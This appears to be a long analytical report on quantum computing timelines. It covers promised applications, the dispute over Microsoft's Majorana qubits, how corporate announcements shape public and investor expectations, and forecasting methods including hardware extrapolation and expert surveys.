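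Quantum computers may have better prospects in simulating how electrons move over time, which Koh and colleagues suggest as an alternative to calculating energies. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* estimates that some simulation problems need a million to a billion operations, compared with a billion or more for chemistry in general. Kammerlander and colleagues still consider simulation perhaps the leading application, although they include calculating a molecule's lowest energy among the problems for which the evidence is abstract. Nobody has yet defined a family of molecules that are reliably hard for classical computers and manageable for quantum ones.

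### Optimisation

Companies have promised that quantum computers will improve delivery routes, factory schedules and investment portfolios. For general problems like these, the known quantum speedup is roughly quadratic, which overtakes classical computers only on impractically long runs. Larger speedups need problems with special structure, such as optimal polynomial intersection, where the task is to find a curve that passes through as many permitted points as possible, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. A quantum algorithm turns this into the problem of correcting errors in a damaged message, for which fast methods exist. It finds better curves than any known fast classical method, and one estimate puts a classically intractable case at about 5.7 million Toffoli gates, far fewer than breaking RSA-2048 takes. The problem is related to coding theory and cryptography, but nobody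 has connected it to delivery routes.

The other optimisation problem on the list is k-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving k variables. For random cases with eight variables per condition, a good classical solver's running time grows as 1.25^n, where n is the number of variables, and simulations suggest 1.11^n for the best quantum method. The quantum computer would become faster at 179 variables, where a run would take about 15 hours on 74 million physical qubits. This comparison assumes that classical time grows exponentially. In October 2026, however, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that 3-SAT has a sub-exponential classical algorithm, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. These results remove the case for quadratic quantum search on 3-SAT when n is large enough.

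### Finance and machine learning

Banks were early customers because they run many random simulations. To price an option, a bank simulates many possible futures for a share and averages the payoffs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so an error of one part in a thousand takes about a million of them. A quantum algorithm needs only about a thousand calls for the same accuracy, a quadratic speedup. But the imagined machine breaks even only after 52 billion calls, which corresponds to an error of about one part in 50 billion. No bank knows the inputs to its models nearly that accurately. In 2023 Troyer, who leads Microsoft's quantum computing work, told Gent that several companies had shrunk or closed their quantum teams, particularly in finance.

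Machine learning seemed to offer much more. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers, with a running time that grew only with the logarithm of the number of customers and products. It looked like an exponential speedup on a commercially valuable task. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm whose running time grows in the same way, so the quantum speedup was not exponential.

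Tang noticed that the quantum algorithm relied on the data already being stored in a special structure. The same structure lets a classical computer pick entries at random, choosing large ones more often, and a modest sample is enough to approximate the main patterns in customers' tastes. Tang's first version of the classical algorithm was too slow for practical use, but it reduced the quantum advantage from exponential to polynomial. Tang and others then did the same for several other quantum machine-learning algorithms. Huang and colleagues use quantum recommendation systems as an example in discussing whether anyone can predict a quantum advantage.

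Tang's method works when a few patterns explain most of the data, as with customers' tastes, so it doesn't rule out every quantum speedup in machine learning. The remaining proposals still require loading data into the quantum computer. Aaronson told Gent that scepticism about the claims for machine learning, optimisation and finance "was always warranted".

### What noisy machines have done

Noisy machines would help with even fewer problems, because strong speedups need long computations, which these machines can't run reliably. Companies hoped that short programs would be good enough for some chemistry and optimisation. BCG had to revise its near-term estimate because it relied on this assumption. Merck KGaA's group studied the question for about six years and concluded that quantum computing would have no significant effect on industry before fault tolerance, apart from possible uses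 in a few very specialised problems.

The experiments on noisy quantum computers that come closest to practical science have not beaten classical computers. *Which problems will quantum computers solve—and when?* (Merali, 2026) describes a March 2026 result in which IBM processors, using 50 qubits or fewer, correctly predicted how neutrons scatter from a magnetic crystal. The researchers noted that classical computers could do this faster and more accurately. Another approach uses the quantum computer only to pick out a molecule's most important electron arrangements, from which a classical computer calculates the energy. Kammerlander and colleagues object that picking the arrangements is not the slow part, so the method doesn't seem to lead to an advantage on larger molecules.

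### Uses found after the machine

Optimists reply that people also found most uses of early classical computers after building them. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate artillery tables, and its engineers were not planning for later uses such as spreadsheets and web search. Theorists have had to design quantum algorithms without a large machine to test them on. With one, they might find methods that work before anyone can prove why, as Google's researchers argued in 2017.

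The comparison with ENIAC supports the optimists less than it seems to. ENIAC was useful from the start because it did arithmetic far faster than people, and every later use of computers also needed fast arithmetic. A quantum computer is slower at arithmetic, so each new use needs its own algorithm with a large speedup. Researchers keep finding such algorithms. Recent examples include the method for optimal polynomial intersection and the quartic speedups for noisy data. Troyer argues that even a short list of uses could matter a great deal if it includes materials, since whole ages of history are named after them. That is a good reason to build the machine, but forecasters still can't date a use that depends on an algorithm nobody has found.

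## How a laboratory result becomes a public expectation

Predicted dates for useful quantum computers often reach the public within a day of a laboratory result. Physicists write the result up for a journal, a company announces it, journalists condense the announcement, and investors or governments decide whether to pay for the next stage. At each step, people have reasons to prefer the stronger version of the claim. Microsoft went through this sequence twice with its topological qubit, first with a paper that was later retracted and then with claims about a chip that physicists still dispute.

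### What a topological qubit is supposed to do

Microsoft aims to build a qubit that makes few errors to begin with, while most laboratories accept noisy qubits and plan to correct the errors. Microsoft's design uses a thin semiconductor wire in contact with a superconductor, close to absolute zero and in a strong magnetic field. In theory, a wire in the right state shares an unpaired electron between its two ends, which host states called Majorana zero modes. The qubit stores its 0 or 1 in the wire's parity, meaning whether the wire holds an even or an odd number of electrons. Noise at one end can't easily disturb the parity, because neither end holds the information alone.

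The protection depends on an energy gap, the minimum energy a stray electron needs to exist in the wire. Without a gap, stray electrons come and go, which flips the parity. Defects in the wire can also produce ordinary states that look like Majorana modes in many measurements. Most of the dispute is about whether Microsoft has distinguished these states from Majorana modes.

### A forecast ahead of the qubit

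Microsoft claimed early that the physics was nearly finished. In November 2016, when it put Todd Holmdahl in charge of building a quantum computer, he said in the company's announcement that Microsoft was at "an inflection point" and ready to go from research to engineering.

In March 2018 a group in Delft working with Microsoft reported in *Nature* that the conductance at the end of such a wire levelled off at exactly the value theory predicts for a Majorana mode. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft predicts five-year wait for quantum computing in Azure*, Holmdahl said that year that Microsoft's quantum computer could be part of its cloud service within five years, while industry experts expected to wait ten. He said that rivals would need a million qubits where Microsoft would need a thousand, and that Microsoft's error rate was "three to four orders of magnitude better". That error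 rate was for a device that did not exist, since he also said the company was only "very close to figuring out a topological qubit".

Holmdahl made similar promises to the US Senate that September. In *Written Testimony of Todd Holmdahl* (2018), he called the quantum revolution "essential and inevitable" and asked for public money for training, research and algorithms. He compared American spending of $200 million to $250 million a year with an estimated $244 million in China, and said that more investment would shorten the timeline. Politicians who accept that framing can present the spending as a race to win, and the company gets a larger field with more trained staff to hire.

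The testimony also shows how a calculation can be repeated without its limits. Holmdahl said that a quantum computer would let researchers understand in "weeks or days" how microbes make fertiliser. The 2016 estimate by Reiher and colleagues was 12 to 130 days for one of the many energies needed for such an explanation. He also said that a classical supercomputer could not do the job in the lifetime of the universe, but a classical calculation of one such energy has since reached about chemical accuracy.

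The authors retracted the *Nature* paper in March 2021, after two physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained fuller data from the Delft experiment. Over the wider range, some measurements missed the predicted value by more than their error bars. Howlett (2026) explains in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* that imperfections in the material could have produced the signal. Outside experts who reviewed the case found no fabrication and thought that the authors, in their excitement, had overlooked data that did not fit. Publishing all the data would have corrected the claim at once, but the correction took three years, and by then Microsoft had already made its forecast.

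The five years in Microsoft's first forecast ended in 2023, and that year the company made a new forecast twice as long. It said it would build a "quantum supercomputer" within ten years and proposed a new measure of performance to go with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Says It Will Build a Quantum Supercomputer Within Ten Years*. Azure customers could by then rent quantum computers made by other companies, but Microsoft had none of its own to offer.

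### Majorana 1: from a parity measurement to a "proven" technology

On 19 February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip with eight of its qubits and, the company said, room for a million. *Nature* published the supporting experiment the same day. In *Interferometric Single-Shot Parity Measurement in an InAs-Al Hybrid Device*, Aghaee, Alcaraz Ramirez and colleagues connected both ends of a wire to a quantum dot, a tiny device that stores charge. The wire's parity affects how much charge the dot can hold and how it reflects microwaves. The team read the parity in one attempt with an error of about 1 percent.

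The paper acknowledged that an ordinary, non-topological superconductor might produce the same effect. *Nature*'s editors added a note to the published referee reports saying that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes in the devices. Microsoft's announcement, however, described "the world's first topological qubit", concluded that "the foundational technology is proven", and promised a fault-tolerant prototype "in years, not decades". Microsoft based the stronger claim partly on further data it had shown at a meeting, but it presented the *Nature* paper as part of the demonstration. Both the paper and the announcement came from Microsoft, so the caveat was not lost through a journalist's misunderstanding.

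Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the company, research in *Nature* had confirmed the breakthrough. The attribution was accurate, but a reader would assume that the journal's referees had endorsed the qubit, when they had approved a paper about reading parity. Fortune also reported that more engineering lay ahead, but that treats the physics as settled and is a weaker warning than saying that the referees had not endorsed the qubit. Journalists get a clear story and a quotable superlative, and few have time on publication day to read the referee reports.

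Independent comment is the usual check on a company's claims. One scientist told the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects expert reactions for journalists, that Microsoft had built "roughly one half of one qubit". That is a fair description, since the published experiment measured one wire, while Microsoft's basic qubit, the tetron, has two and needs a second kind of measurement that links them. The same scientist called the work a significant step and advised cautious optimism.

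In medicine, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014). When a release gave readers stronger advice than the paper did, 58 percent of the news stories did so too, compared with 17 percent when the release did not. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, and medicine may differ from quantum physics. But it suggests that making press releases accurate would help more than asking reporters to catch errors in them.

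### How selection for a test became evidence

Microsoft's announcement also cited DARPA, which had chosen it as one of two companies for the final phase of a programme on quantum machines. Microsoft viewed this "as validation of our roadmap". The programme tests whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer much sooner than most people predict, according to Chicago Quantum Exchange's *CQE partners Microsoft and PsiQuantum advance to final phase*. DARPA had judged at an earlier stage that Microsoft could plausibly build such a machine, and then reviewed its designs. DARPA's experts have also seen results that Microsoft keeps private, so their decision deserves some weight, although it was only a decision to continue testing.

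Public money followed in April 2025, when Maryland and DARPA agreed to set up a centre for testing quantum technology. The agreement offered up to $100 million in federal funds to match the state's spending, and some of the money was to go to a Microsoft research centre, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD to Host Microsoft Quantum Research Center in Discovery District*. When the project became public in September, the Maryland Governor's Office called Majorana 1 the first quantum chip powered by a topological qubit design and said it could lead to commercial systems several years earlier than predicted. By then physicists had been disputing the qubit claim for months. The state would gain jobs and a reputation from the strong version of the claim, and it had little reason to investigate it when a federal agency was already doing so.

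Each endorsement made the next one easier. Microsoft cited DARPA's choice as support for its roadmap, and the state cited both DARPA's involvement and Microsoft's description of the chip. Only DARPA was in a position to test the hardware, and it had not reported a result. But a reader who found the same claim from a company, a journal, a federal agency and a governor could reasonably think that all four had checked it.

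### The physicists' objections

Three weeks after the announcement, Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, posted a detailed criticism, *Comment on “Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices”* (2025). He could do so quickly because Microsoft had published its data and code, an improvement on 2018. Legg criticized the test Microsoft had used to choose where to operate its wires. The test, called the topological gap protocol, takes electrical measurements across a range of magnetic fields and voltages and marks the regions where the wire appears to have a gap.

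Legg found that the test result depended on the range of magnetic field the data covered. One device passed with data from 1.5 to 3 tesla but failed with data from 1.5 to 2.2 tesla, although the team had read the parity at 1.8 tesla, which lies inside both ranges. How far the experimenters later raised the field can't affect whether the wire has a gap at 1.8 tesla. Choosing a different setting for the contacts at the wire's ends could also reverse the result.

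Legg also checked the team's answer to the referees, who had asked whether other regions passed the test. The team had replied that only one region passed in each measurement. Legg found at least one more in one of the devices. The published chart left it out because the plotting code highlighted only the largest region. The parity reading should have worked there as well, so the team missed a chance to repeat the experiment. Legg then looked at the underlying electrical data, which the paper had not shown, and saw many low-energy states and no clear gap. He concluded that the signal probably came from disorder in the wire.

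In June 2026 *Nature* published a formal criticism by Legg with a reply from Microsoft's team, which argued that the measurements justify the claim of a topological qubit (Howlett, 2026, *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*). Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said the company stood by its results and that DARPA had independently evaluated both the public and the private ones. Frolov said the paper had no scientific value and probably needed to be retracted.

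Legg's case against the test is strong, because anyone can run the same code on the same data. It does not prove that the wires have no gap, and it is even weaker evidence about Microsoft's newer wires. But the burden of proof is on Microsoft, which made the positive claim and whose own paper did not rule out the ordinary explanation. Results that an ordinary wire could not produce would do more to settle the matter than further argument over the old data. Microsoft's 2025 roadmap listed the next steps as entangling two qubits and performing "braiding" operations, which use the special way Majorana modes change when they swap places.

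### Majorana 2 and the date of 2029

Three weeks before that exchange, on 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced another chip, which used lead instead of aluminium as the superconductor. By Microsoft's measurements, the change more than doubled the gap. Nayak wrote in *The Majorana 2 quantum processor* that the qubits were 1,000 times more reliable, with lifetimes averaging 20 seconds, and that Microsoft now expected a scalable quantum computer by 2029. The target had been 2035, according to Neowin's *Microsoft unveils Majorana 2 quantum chip, accelerating commercial timeline to 2029*. Nayak's account gives no results for entanglement or braiding.

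InternetUA's *DARPA перевірить квантову технологію Microsoft* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the critics' view that Microsoft's 20-second figure may measure the stability of one electronic state and not the reliability of a complete qubit. Microsoft's earlier figures make this plausible. In 2025 it wrote that parity flipped about once per millisecond, and Nayak gives the qubit lifetime on the older chip as one to 12 milliseconds. A wire that keeps its parity for 20 seconds preserves a 0 or a 1, as an ordinary memory does. A qubit must also preserve the combination of the two, which can fail in a different way and much sooner, as the phase flips of cat qubits show.

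That distinction rarely reached the public. Afifi-Sabet (2026) stated the reliability gain as fact in the headline, *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*, but also asked there why the processor was so controversial. The summary attributed to Microsoft a claim of 20 seconds of "quantum coherence", a term that normally covers the whole quantum state. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Microsoft announced a breakthrough in quantum computing*, expressed no doubt. Howlett led with outside experts who thought the device had never worked.

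Microsoft opened the Maryland centre, where DARPA gets on-site access to the hardware, in September 2026 (Udinmwen, 2026, *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet*). At the end of November, DARPA was still evaluating the technology and had given no final results (Савенко, 2026, *Microsoft заявила о квантовом прорыве*). Testing by independent people with direct access to the device is the best correction available, but it will help the public only if DARPA publishes enough of its findings.

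| Year | Microsoft's statement | Date implied | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ready to go from research to engineering | None | Physicists still dispute the basic qubit | Microsoft |
| 2018 | Quantum computer in its cloud within five years | 2023 | Missed | Computer Weekly |
| 2023 | "Quantum supercomputer" within ten years | 2033 | Replaced by an earlier date | Tom's Hardware |
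| 2025 | Fault-tolerant prototype in "years, not decades" | None | Open | Microsoft |
| 2026 | Scalable, practical machine | 2029 | Open | Nayak |

The 2025 wording was the safest of these for Microsoft, since a prototype in 2044 would arguably still satisfy it. The 2029 date is better because it will be clear by the end of that year whether the forecast came true.

### What a date is worth on the stock market

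Jensen Huang's remarks moved share prices without any laboratory result. On 7 January 2025 he told analysts that 15 years would be early for very useful quantum computers, 30 would be late, and many people would believe 20. The next day shares in the quantum computing company Rigetti fell by about 45 percent, IonQ's by about 39 percent and D-Wave's by about 36 percent. All three had risen several-fold in the previous months, partly because of excitement over Google's Willow chip. D-Wave's chief executive said that Huang was "dead wrong", because businesses were already using its machines. Google responded with its forecast of five years (Allwork.Space, *Microsoft claims quantum computing is years not decades away*, 2025).

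The value of these companies depends heavily on when investors expect useful machines to arrive. If a company's whole value lies in profits that begin at that point, and investors discount future money by 15 percent a year, moving the arrival from five years away to 20 would divide the value by about eight. A 40 percent fall corresponds to a delay of less than four years, so on these assumptions investors moved only a small part of the way towards Huang's date. Executives also have an incentive to forecast earlier dates, because persuading investors that the machines will come five years sooner would double the share price.

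Huang had commercial interests on both sides, because Nvidia sells the classical chips that quantum computers would have to beat and also sells equipment to quantum laboratories. In March 2025 he invited the heads of several quantum companies to an Nvidia conference, joked that they had come to explain why he was wrong, and said he had been surprised to learn that some of their companies were publicly traded. Nvidia announced a quantum research centre in Boston the same week. In June he told an audience in Paris that quantum computing was "reaching an inflection point", the phrase Holmdahl had used in 2016, and quantum shares rose. Nobody had shown a useful machine in the meantime, so Huang's change of tone is poor evidence about the technology.

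The shares were so sensitive partly because the companies had gone public early. IonQ joined the stock market in 2021, and Rigetti and D-Wave in 2022, by merging with special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC is a shell company that raises money from investors, lists on an exchange and then looks for a private business to merge with. Its founders usually lose their stake if they find no business in time, so they gain from completing a deal even when other shareholders lose money.

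SPACs also made it easier to present forecasts to investors. Companies rarely publish projections in an ordinary US share offering, because the law that protects honest forecasts from lawsuits does not cover such offerings. Many lawyers thought it did cover SPAC mergers, so companies with little revenue could show investors sales forecasts for years ahead. The US regulator removed that protection in January 2024, after the three quantum companies had already listed.

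### New names for success

Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012, and Google used it in 2019. Critics disliked its echo of white supremacy, and IBM argued that the public would misunderstand it, so companies switched to "quantum advantage." The objections were reasonable, but "advantage" sounds more like a practical benefit, even though it often refers to the same kind of test.

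The word "utility" is confusing because IBM and DARPA use it differently. In 2023, IBM used it for a magnet simulation that classical computers soon reproduced, while DARPA's "utility-scale" computer must be worth more than it costs. A reader who had seen IBM's claim could easily think that DARPA was looking for something IBM already had. IBM now uses another term, "industry impact", for the useful machine it is still working toward.

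Some new terms, such as "logical qubits", convey more than the old ones. A change of name becomes misleading when a forecast made under the old meaning is judged by the new one. Writing down the test and the date before the experiment avoids this problem.

### Do the promises pay for the research?

Sankar Das Sarma of the University of Maryland is a critic the industry cannot easily dismiss, because he helped to propose topological qubits with Nayak and the mathematician Michael Freedman, who started Microsoft's programme. In a 2022 article for MIT Technology Review, *Quantum computing has a hype problem*, he called the qubits of the time a great scientific achievement that brought a useful computer no closer, and compared the effort to building a modern smartphone out of vacuum tubes. He supported the research but objected to selling it as a business that would soon be profitable. His comparison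 now looks too harsh for qubits in general, because error correction has worked on several kinds of hardware since 2024, but it still fits the claims about near-term profits.

*Is everything quantum 'spooky and weird'?* (Meinsma, Kristensen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 501 TEDx talks about quantum science or technology. Speakers mentioned benefits more often than risks and concentrated on computing at the expense of other quantum technologies. The study did not check whether particular promises were accurate, so it cannot show whether speakers exaggerated.

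The best defence of ambitious promises is that slow research needs money for decades, and researchers who make cautious forecasts rarely get it. Google forecast short-term returns in 2017 that did not come, but seven years later its laboratory showed error correction working below the threshold. A company that had demanded revenue by 2022 might have closed the laboratory before then. Governments also fund the field, and Constellation Research's *Microsoft rolls our Majorana 2 and bets new materials accelerate quantum computing* (2026) reports that IBM recently obtained $1 billion from the US government for a quantum chip foundry. Nobody can know how much of this money would have come without the promises.

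Defenders also point out, correctly, that many scientists were careful in their own papers, including the group that factored 15 in 2001 and Google's researchers in 2017. This clears many individual researchers of blame, but it does less to excuse their employers, who knew about the caveats and often left them out of the announcements.

Who loses money when a forecast is wrong also matters. Microsoft mostly spent its own money on Majorana qubits and can afford to be wrong. Small investors who bought shares in early 2025 could not examine the hardware, and neither could Maryland's taxpayers. An inflated date harms them even if the research eventually succeeds. Funders can also pay for ambitious work without a false forecast. The ARDA panel presented its 2012 goal as an aim rather than a forecast, and American funding for the field continued after researchers missed it.

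## Methods of forecasting quantum computers

Companies and officials have rarely explained how they arrived at their dates. A few forecasters have used explicit methods that outsiders can examine and repeat. Some extend past hardware trends, while others survey experts every year, pool predictions from online volunteers, or send engineers to inspect companies' designs. Few of the forecast dates have passed, but parts of each method can already be checked against events since 2015.

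### Extending the trend in hardware

The simplest method assumes that the number of qubits in a quantum computer will double at regular intervals, as the number of transistors on a classical chip has done about every two years under Moore's law. *Timelines* starts from about a thousand qubits in 2024 and sets a target of a million, which is ten doublings away. The forecast depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which nobody knows. Doubling every two years would reach the target in 2044, and doubling every year would reach it in 2034. IBM and the neutral-atom companies Pasqal and QuEra hoped to double every seven to nine months, which would reach it in about 2031. The chapter's own estimate for the first applications is 2035 to 2040.

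Counting qubits also ignores how good they are. Sevilla and Riedel therefore combined the number of qubits and their error rate into one index, which they called generalized logical qubits:

N_L = N / [4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1]²

Here N is the number of physical qubits, p is the error rate of two-qubit gates, and p_th is the threshold, which they put at 1 percent. p_L is the error rate they required of a logical qubit, 10^-18, which is low enough for computations of about a trillion steps. The squared bracket is the number of physical qubits that one logical qubit needs in the surface code. The index can be less than 1, so it also scores machines too small to hold a single logical qubit.

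If one gate in a thousand fails, √10 × p / p_L is 10^15.5 and p_th / p is 10, so their logarithms are 15.5 and 1. The bracket is then 4 × 15.5 / 1 + 1 = 63, and 63² is 3,969, so one logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical ones. Sevilla and Riedel assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take 4,100 logical qubits, which at this error rate means about 16 million physical qubits.

To forecast when such a machine would exist, they collected the published figures for 39 superconducting devices from 2007 to 2020. They kept only the devices that set a record for the most qubits or the lowest error rate. They fitted a line to the logarithm of each kind of record and extended both lines into the future. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 1,000 random samples from the 39 devices, allowing repeats, and made a new forecast from each sample.

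The median of these forecasts for the first generalized logical qubit is early 2030, and the middle 90 percent fall between early 2026 and early 2033. For breaking RSA-2048, the median is early 2050, and the middle 90 percent fall between mid-2039 and mid-2058.

Sevilla and Riedel considered the model optimistic and presented it as a rough upper limit on the speed of progress. It assumes that error rates will keep falling exponentially, which many experts doubt. It also pairs the best qubit count from one device with the best error rate from another, although devices with more qubits tended to have worse gates. The data were also limited, with the error-rate trend in a typical sample based on only six record-setting devices. When they started the data in 2014 instead of 2007, the forecast dates were much earlier, and they wrote that this sensitivity reduced their confidence in the main model.

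### How the extrapolation has held up

Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits and a two-qubit error rate of about 0.33 percent. At that rate, the formula requires about 18,000 physical qubits for one logical qubit, so Willow scores about 0.006. Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 ions and a gate error rate of about 0.1 percent, scores about 0.025, although the forecast covered only superconducting machines. A hypothetical chip with the 1,121 qubits of IBM's Condor and a gate error rate of 0.1 percent would still score only 0.28. To meet the median forecast, a superconducting machine would need about 170 times Willow's score by early 2030.

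In Sevilla and Riedel's records, the best score in 2019 was 0.0063, slightly above Willow's. By their index, superconducting hardware made no progress in the five years that led to the first chip below the error-correction threshold. Part of the explanation may be that they included figures from company announcements, which they warned were noisy. The score also increases with a larger chip and a lower error rate on paper, but not with a demonstration that error correction works.

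"Forecasting timelines of quantum computing" gave less than a 5 percent chance that superconducting machines would show "proof-of-concept" fault tolerance before 2026. Many readers would say that Google demonstrated much of this in December 2024, when Willow's larger error-correcting codes outperformed its smaller ones. The forecast was still correct by the paper's index, partly because the index requires a logical qubit that fails once in 10^18 operations, while Willow's failed about once in 700 cycles.

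Before publishing, Sevilla and Riedel tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2015, 2016, 2017 or 2018 and comparing its forecasts with the records of the following years. They reported that nine of the ten results fell inside the 90 percent range, which is the expected share. But the ten forecasts covered only four years of records, and the ranges were very wide. The 2019 range, forecast from data up to 2018, ran from 0.0013 to 0.08, a factor of about 60.

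The largest error in Sevilla and Riedel's forecast came from the qubit requirement rather than the hardware trend. They held the requirement at 4,100 logical qubits while theorists kept lowering it. Gidney's 2025 design needs under a million physical qubits at the same error rate, which is about 250 on their index. The index doubles about every 20 months on their median path, so a requirement 16 times smaller would bring the median date for RSA-2048 forward by almost seven years, to about 2043. The Pinnacle design, with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, would bring it forward to about 2038, but its codes need longer-range connections than the surface code does.

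These revised dates may be too early, because Gidney's estimate assumes a grid with no defective qubits, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. (A CRQC is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one that can break encryption now in use.) Real chips have some defects, and working around them takes extra qubits.

A forecaster could also try to extrapolate the falling requirement. *Timelines* mentions that the consultancy McKinsey and the science YouTuber Veritasium have done this, but rejects the approach because there are so few data points. Scientists consulted for the chapter thought the requirement might plausibly fall by a factor of 3 to 10. By May 2025, the requirement for factoring had fallen by a factor of 20.

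Another approach is to let forecasters update the estimate of the resources an attack requires. The Quantum Threat Tracker, a prototype published by NESO, Britain's energy system operator, calculates those resources separately from the hardware timeline. Its developers could therefore add a new factoring method when one appeared, and they found that it needed about 3.5 times fewer qubits but took about 40 times longer to run. This fixes one weakness of the 2020 model, though the date still depends on how fast the user assumes hardware will grow. With the default settings, the tool's demonstration forecast that RSA-2048 would be broken in 2051.

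### Asking the experts

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body concerned with financial risk, has published a survey of quantum computing experts every year since 2019. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ conduct it. They ask how likely it is that, within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. They have kept the question the same so that readers can compare answers across years (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, 2024).

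Each expert chooses one of seven probability ranges, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1 percent) to "extremely likely" (above 99 percent). The ranges differ in width, and the middle one runs from 30 to 70 percent. Mosca and Piani then average the answers twice, once using the bottom of every range and once using the top.

On the ten-year question in 2024, 15 of 32 experts put the chance below 5 percent, seven between 5 and 30, five between 30 and 70, three between 70 and 95, and two between 95 and 99. The two averages were about 19 and 34 percent, but the median expert chose the range from 5 to 30 percent. The five most confident experts account for about two-thirds of the lower average, and Mosca and Piani warn that outliers can distort it.

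The experts' comments varied, as did their estimates. One put the odds of a quantum computer breaking RSA within ten years near zero but thought progress could speed up very suddenly. Another never went above 50 percent for any date, because in 20 to 25 years researchers would either have built the machine or understood what prevents it.

The next edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, made the threat look much closer. It put the average chance at 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within 15 years. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary with the same title, notes that the ten-year figure is the highest in the series.

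"Within ten years" refers to a later date in each new edition. The table shows the share of experts who rated the machine more than 70 percent likely. Sevilla and Riedel cited the 2019 figures, and the percentages are consistent with a panel of 22 experts.

| Edition | Experts | Likely within about 10 years | Likely within about 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 | 23% (by 2030) | 50% (by 2035) |
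| 2024 | 32 | 16% (by 2034) | 34% (by 2039) |
| 2025 | 26 | 23% (by 2035) | 58% (by 2040) |

Half of the 2019 panel thought a quantum computer would probably break RSA-2048 by 2035, but fewer than a quarter of the 2025 panel did. The share who expected this within about ten years was the same in both surveys, so the expected date moved about six years later. The comparison is rough because the panels were small and their members changed, but it suggests that the record average of 2025 mostly reverses an earlier fall in confidence.

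Mosca and Piani acknowledge, according to Ivezic, that the early surveys gave higher estimates for the mid-2030s than later ones did. They attribute the drop to a change of expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital tightened and some research paused, and they caution against reading it as a slowdown. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that the experts' probabilities partly depend on the field's mood and funding.

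Ivezic raises several other objections. The panel has shrunk from 37 experts in 2023 to 26, and none of them is based in China, which the survey identifies as a rising quantum power. Few respondents work at the companies building fault-tolerant machines. Several of the lowest resource estimates appeared after the experts had answered. He suspects that two or three people choosing a different range could produce much of the year-to-year change.

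That objection goes too far for 2025, when the upper ten-year average rose by 15 points. A rise that large would result if six of the 26 respondents moved from the 5-to-30 range to the 70-to-95 range, and three such moves would explain only half of it. Some of the rise could still come from inviting different people, and some from news the respondents cited, such as Willow and Gidney's estimate.

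Almost everyone involved has a reason to favour early dates. Experts who work on quantum computers depend on funders who believe in the technology, and Mosca and Piani disclose that evolutionQ sells protection against the threat they measure. Ivezic, who recommends that security managers use the survey alongside trackers of engineering progress such as his own, runs a consulting firm in the same business. These interests don't show that the estimates are wrong. In 2019 the experts gave an earlier date than Sevilla and Riedel's deliberately optimistic model, and the requirement has since fallen, which favours the experts' estimate. Unlike an extrapolation from past hardware, experts can also allow for algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

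People who cite experts' probability estimates often leave out the uncertainty. Inside Quantum Technology summarised the 2021 survey of nearly 50 experts as an average of 15 years. Of 40 experts surveyed in 2022, 22 gave a chance of about 50 percent or more within 15 years, and a commentary reduced this to a single year in its title, *Predicting 2037*.

Publishing a forecast of this kind can also make it less accurate. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist in Copenhagen, said in the 2024 survey that once the world has adopted quantum-resistant encryption, sponsors will have much less reason to build a factoring machine. Gea-Banacloche made the same argument in 2003. If organisations respond to the survey by changing their encryption, the machine may come later than the experts expected, or never, even if they judged the physics correctly.

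The 2024 survey also produced a forecast that can be checked sooner. Mosca and Piani asked when quantum computers too small to break encryption would have useful commercial applications. More than half of those who answered put the chance at about 50 percent or more by 2029.

### What one missed date shows

Before the surveys began, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance of breaking RSA-2048 by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. The estimates appeared in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), a note based on a talk in Tokyo. A TechCentral.ie article, *Why quantum computing has the cybersecurity world white-knuckled* (2016), gave the same odds for breaking "fundamental public-key cryptography tools", an easier target because it would include elliptic-curve keys.

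In December 2026 no quantum computer is close to breaking either kind of key. This is only weak evidence against Mosca's forecast, because he put the chance of a break by then at one in seven. Suppose a reader in 2015 found Mosca and a sceptic equally credible, and the sceptic put the chance at one in a thousand. Mosca's forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 86 percent, and the sceptic's gave it 99.9 percent, so the reader should now favour the sceptic by about 54 to 46. If Mosca had put the chance at nine in ten, the reader should now favour the sceptic by about 91 to 9.

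Mosca's original estimates also now imply a lower chance of a code-breaking machine by 2031. He gave a 1/7 chance of one between 2015 and 2026 and a 1/2 chance by 2031, which leaves 5/14 for the last five years. Now that the first period has almost passed without one, the chance by 2031 is 5/14 divided by 6/7, or about 42 percent. That looks high next to Mosca's own survey, in which even the upper average for 2029 was 14 percent. If 2031 also passes without such a machine, the same reader should favour the sceptic by about two to one.

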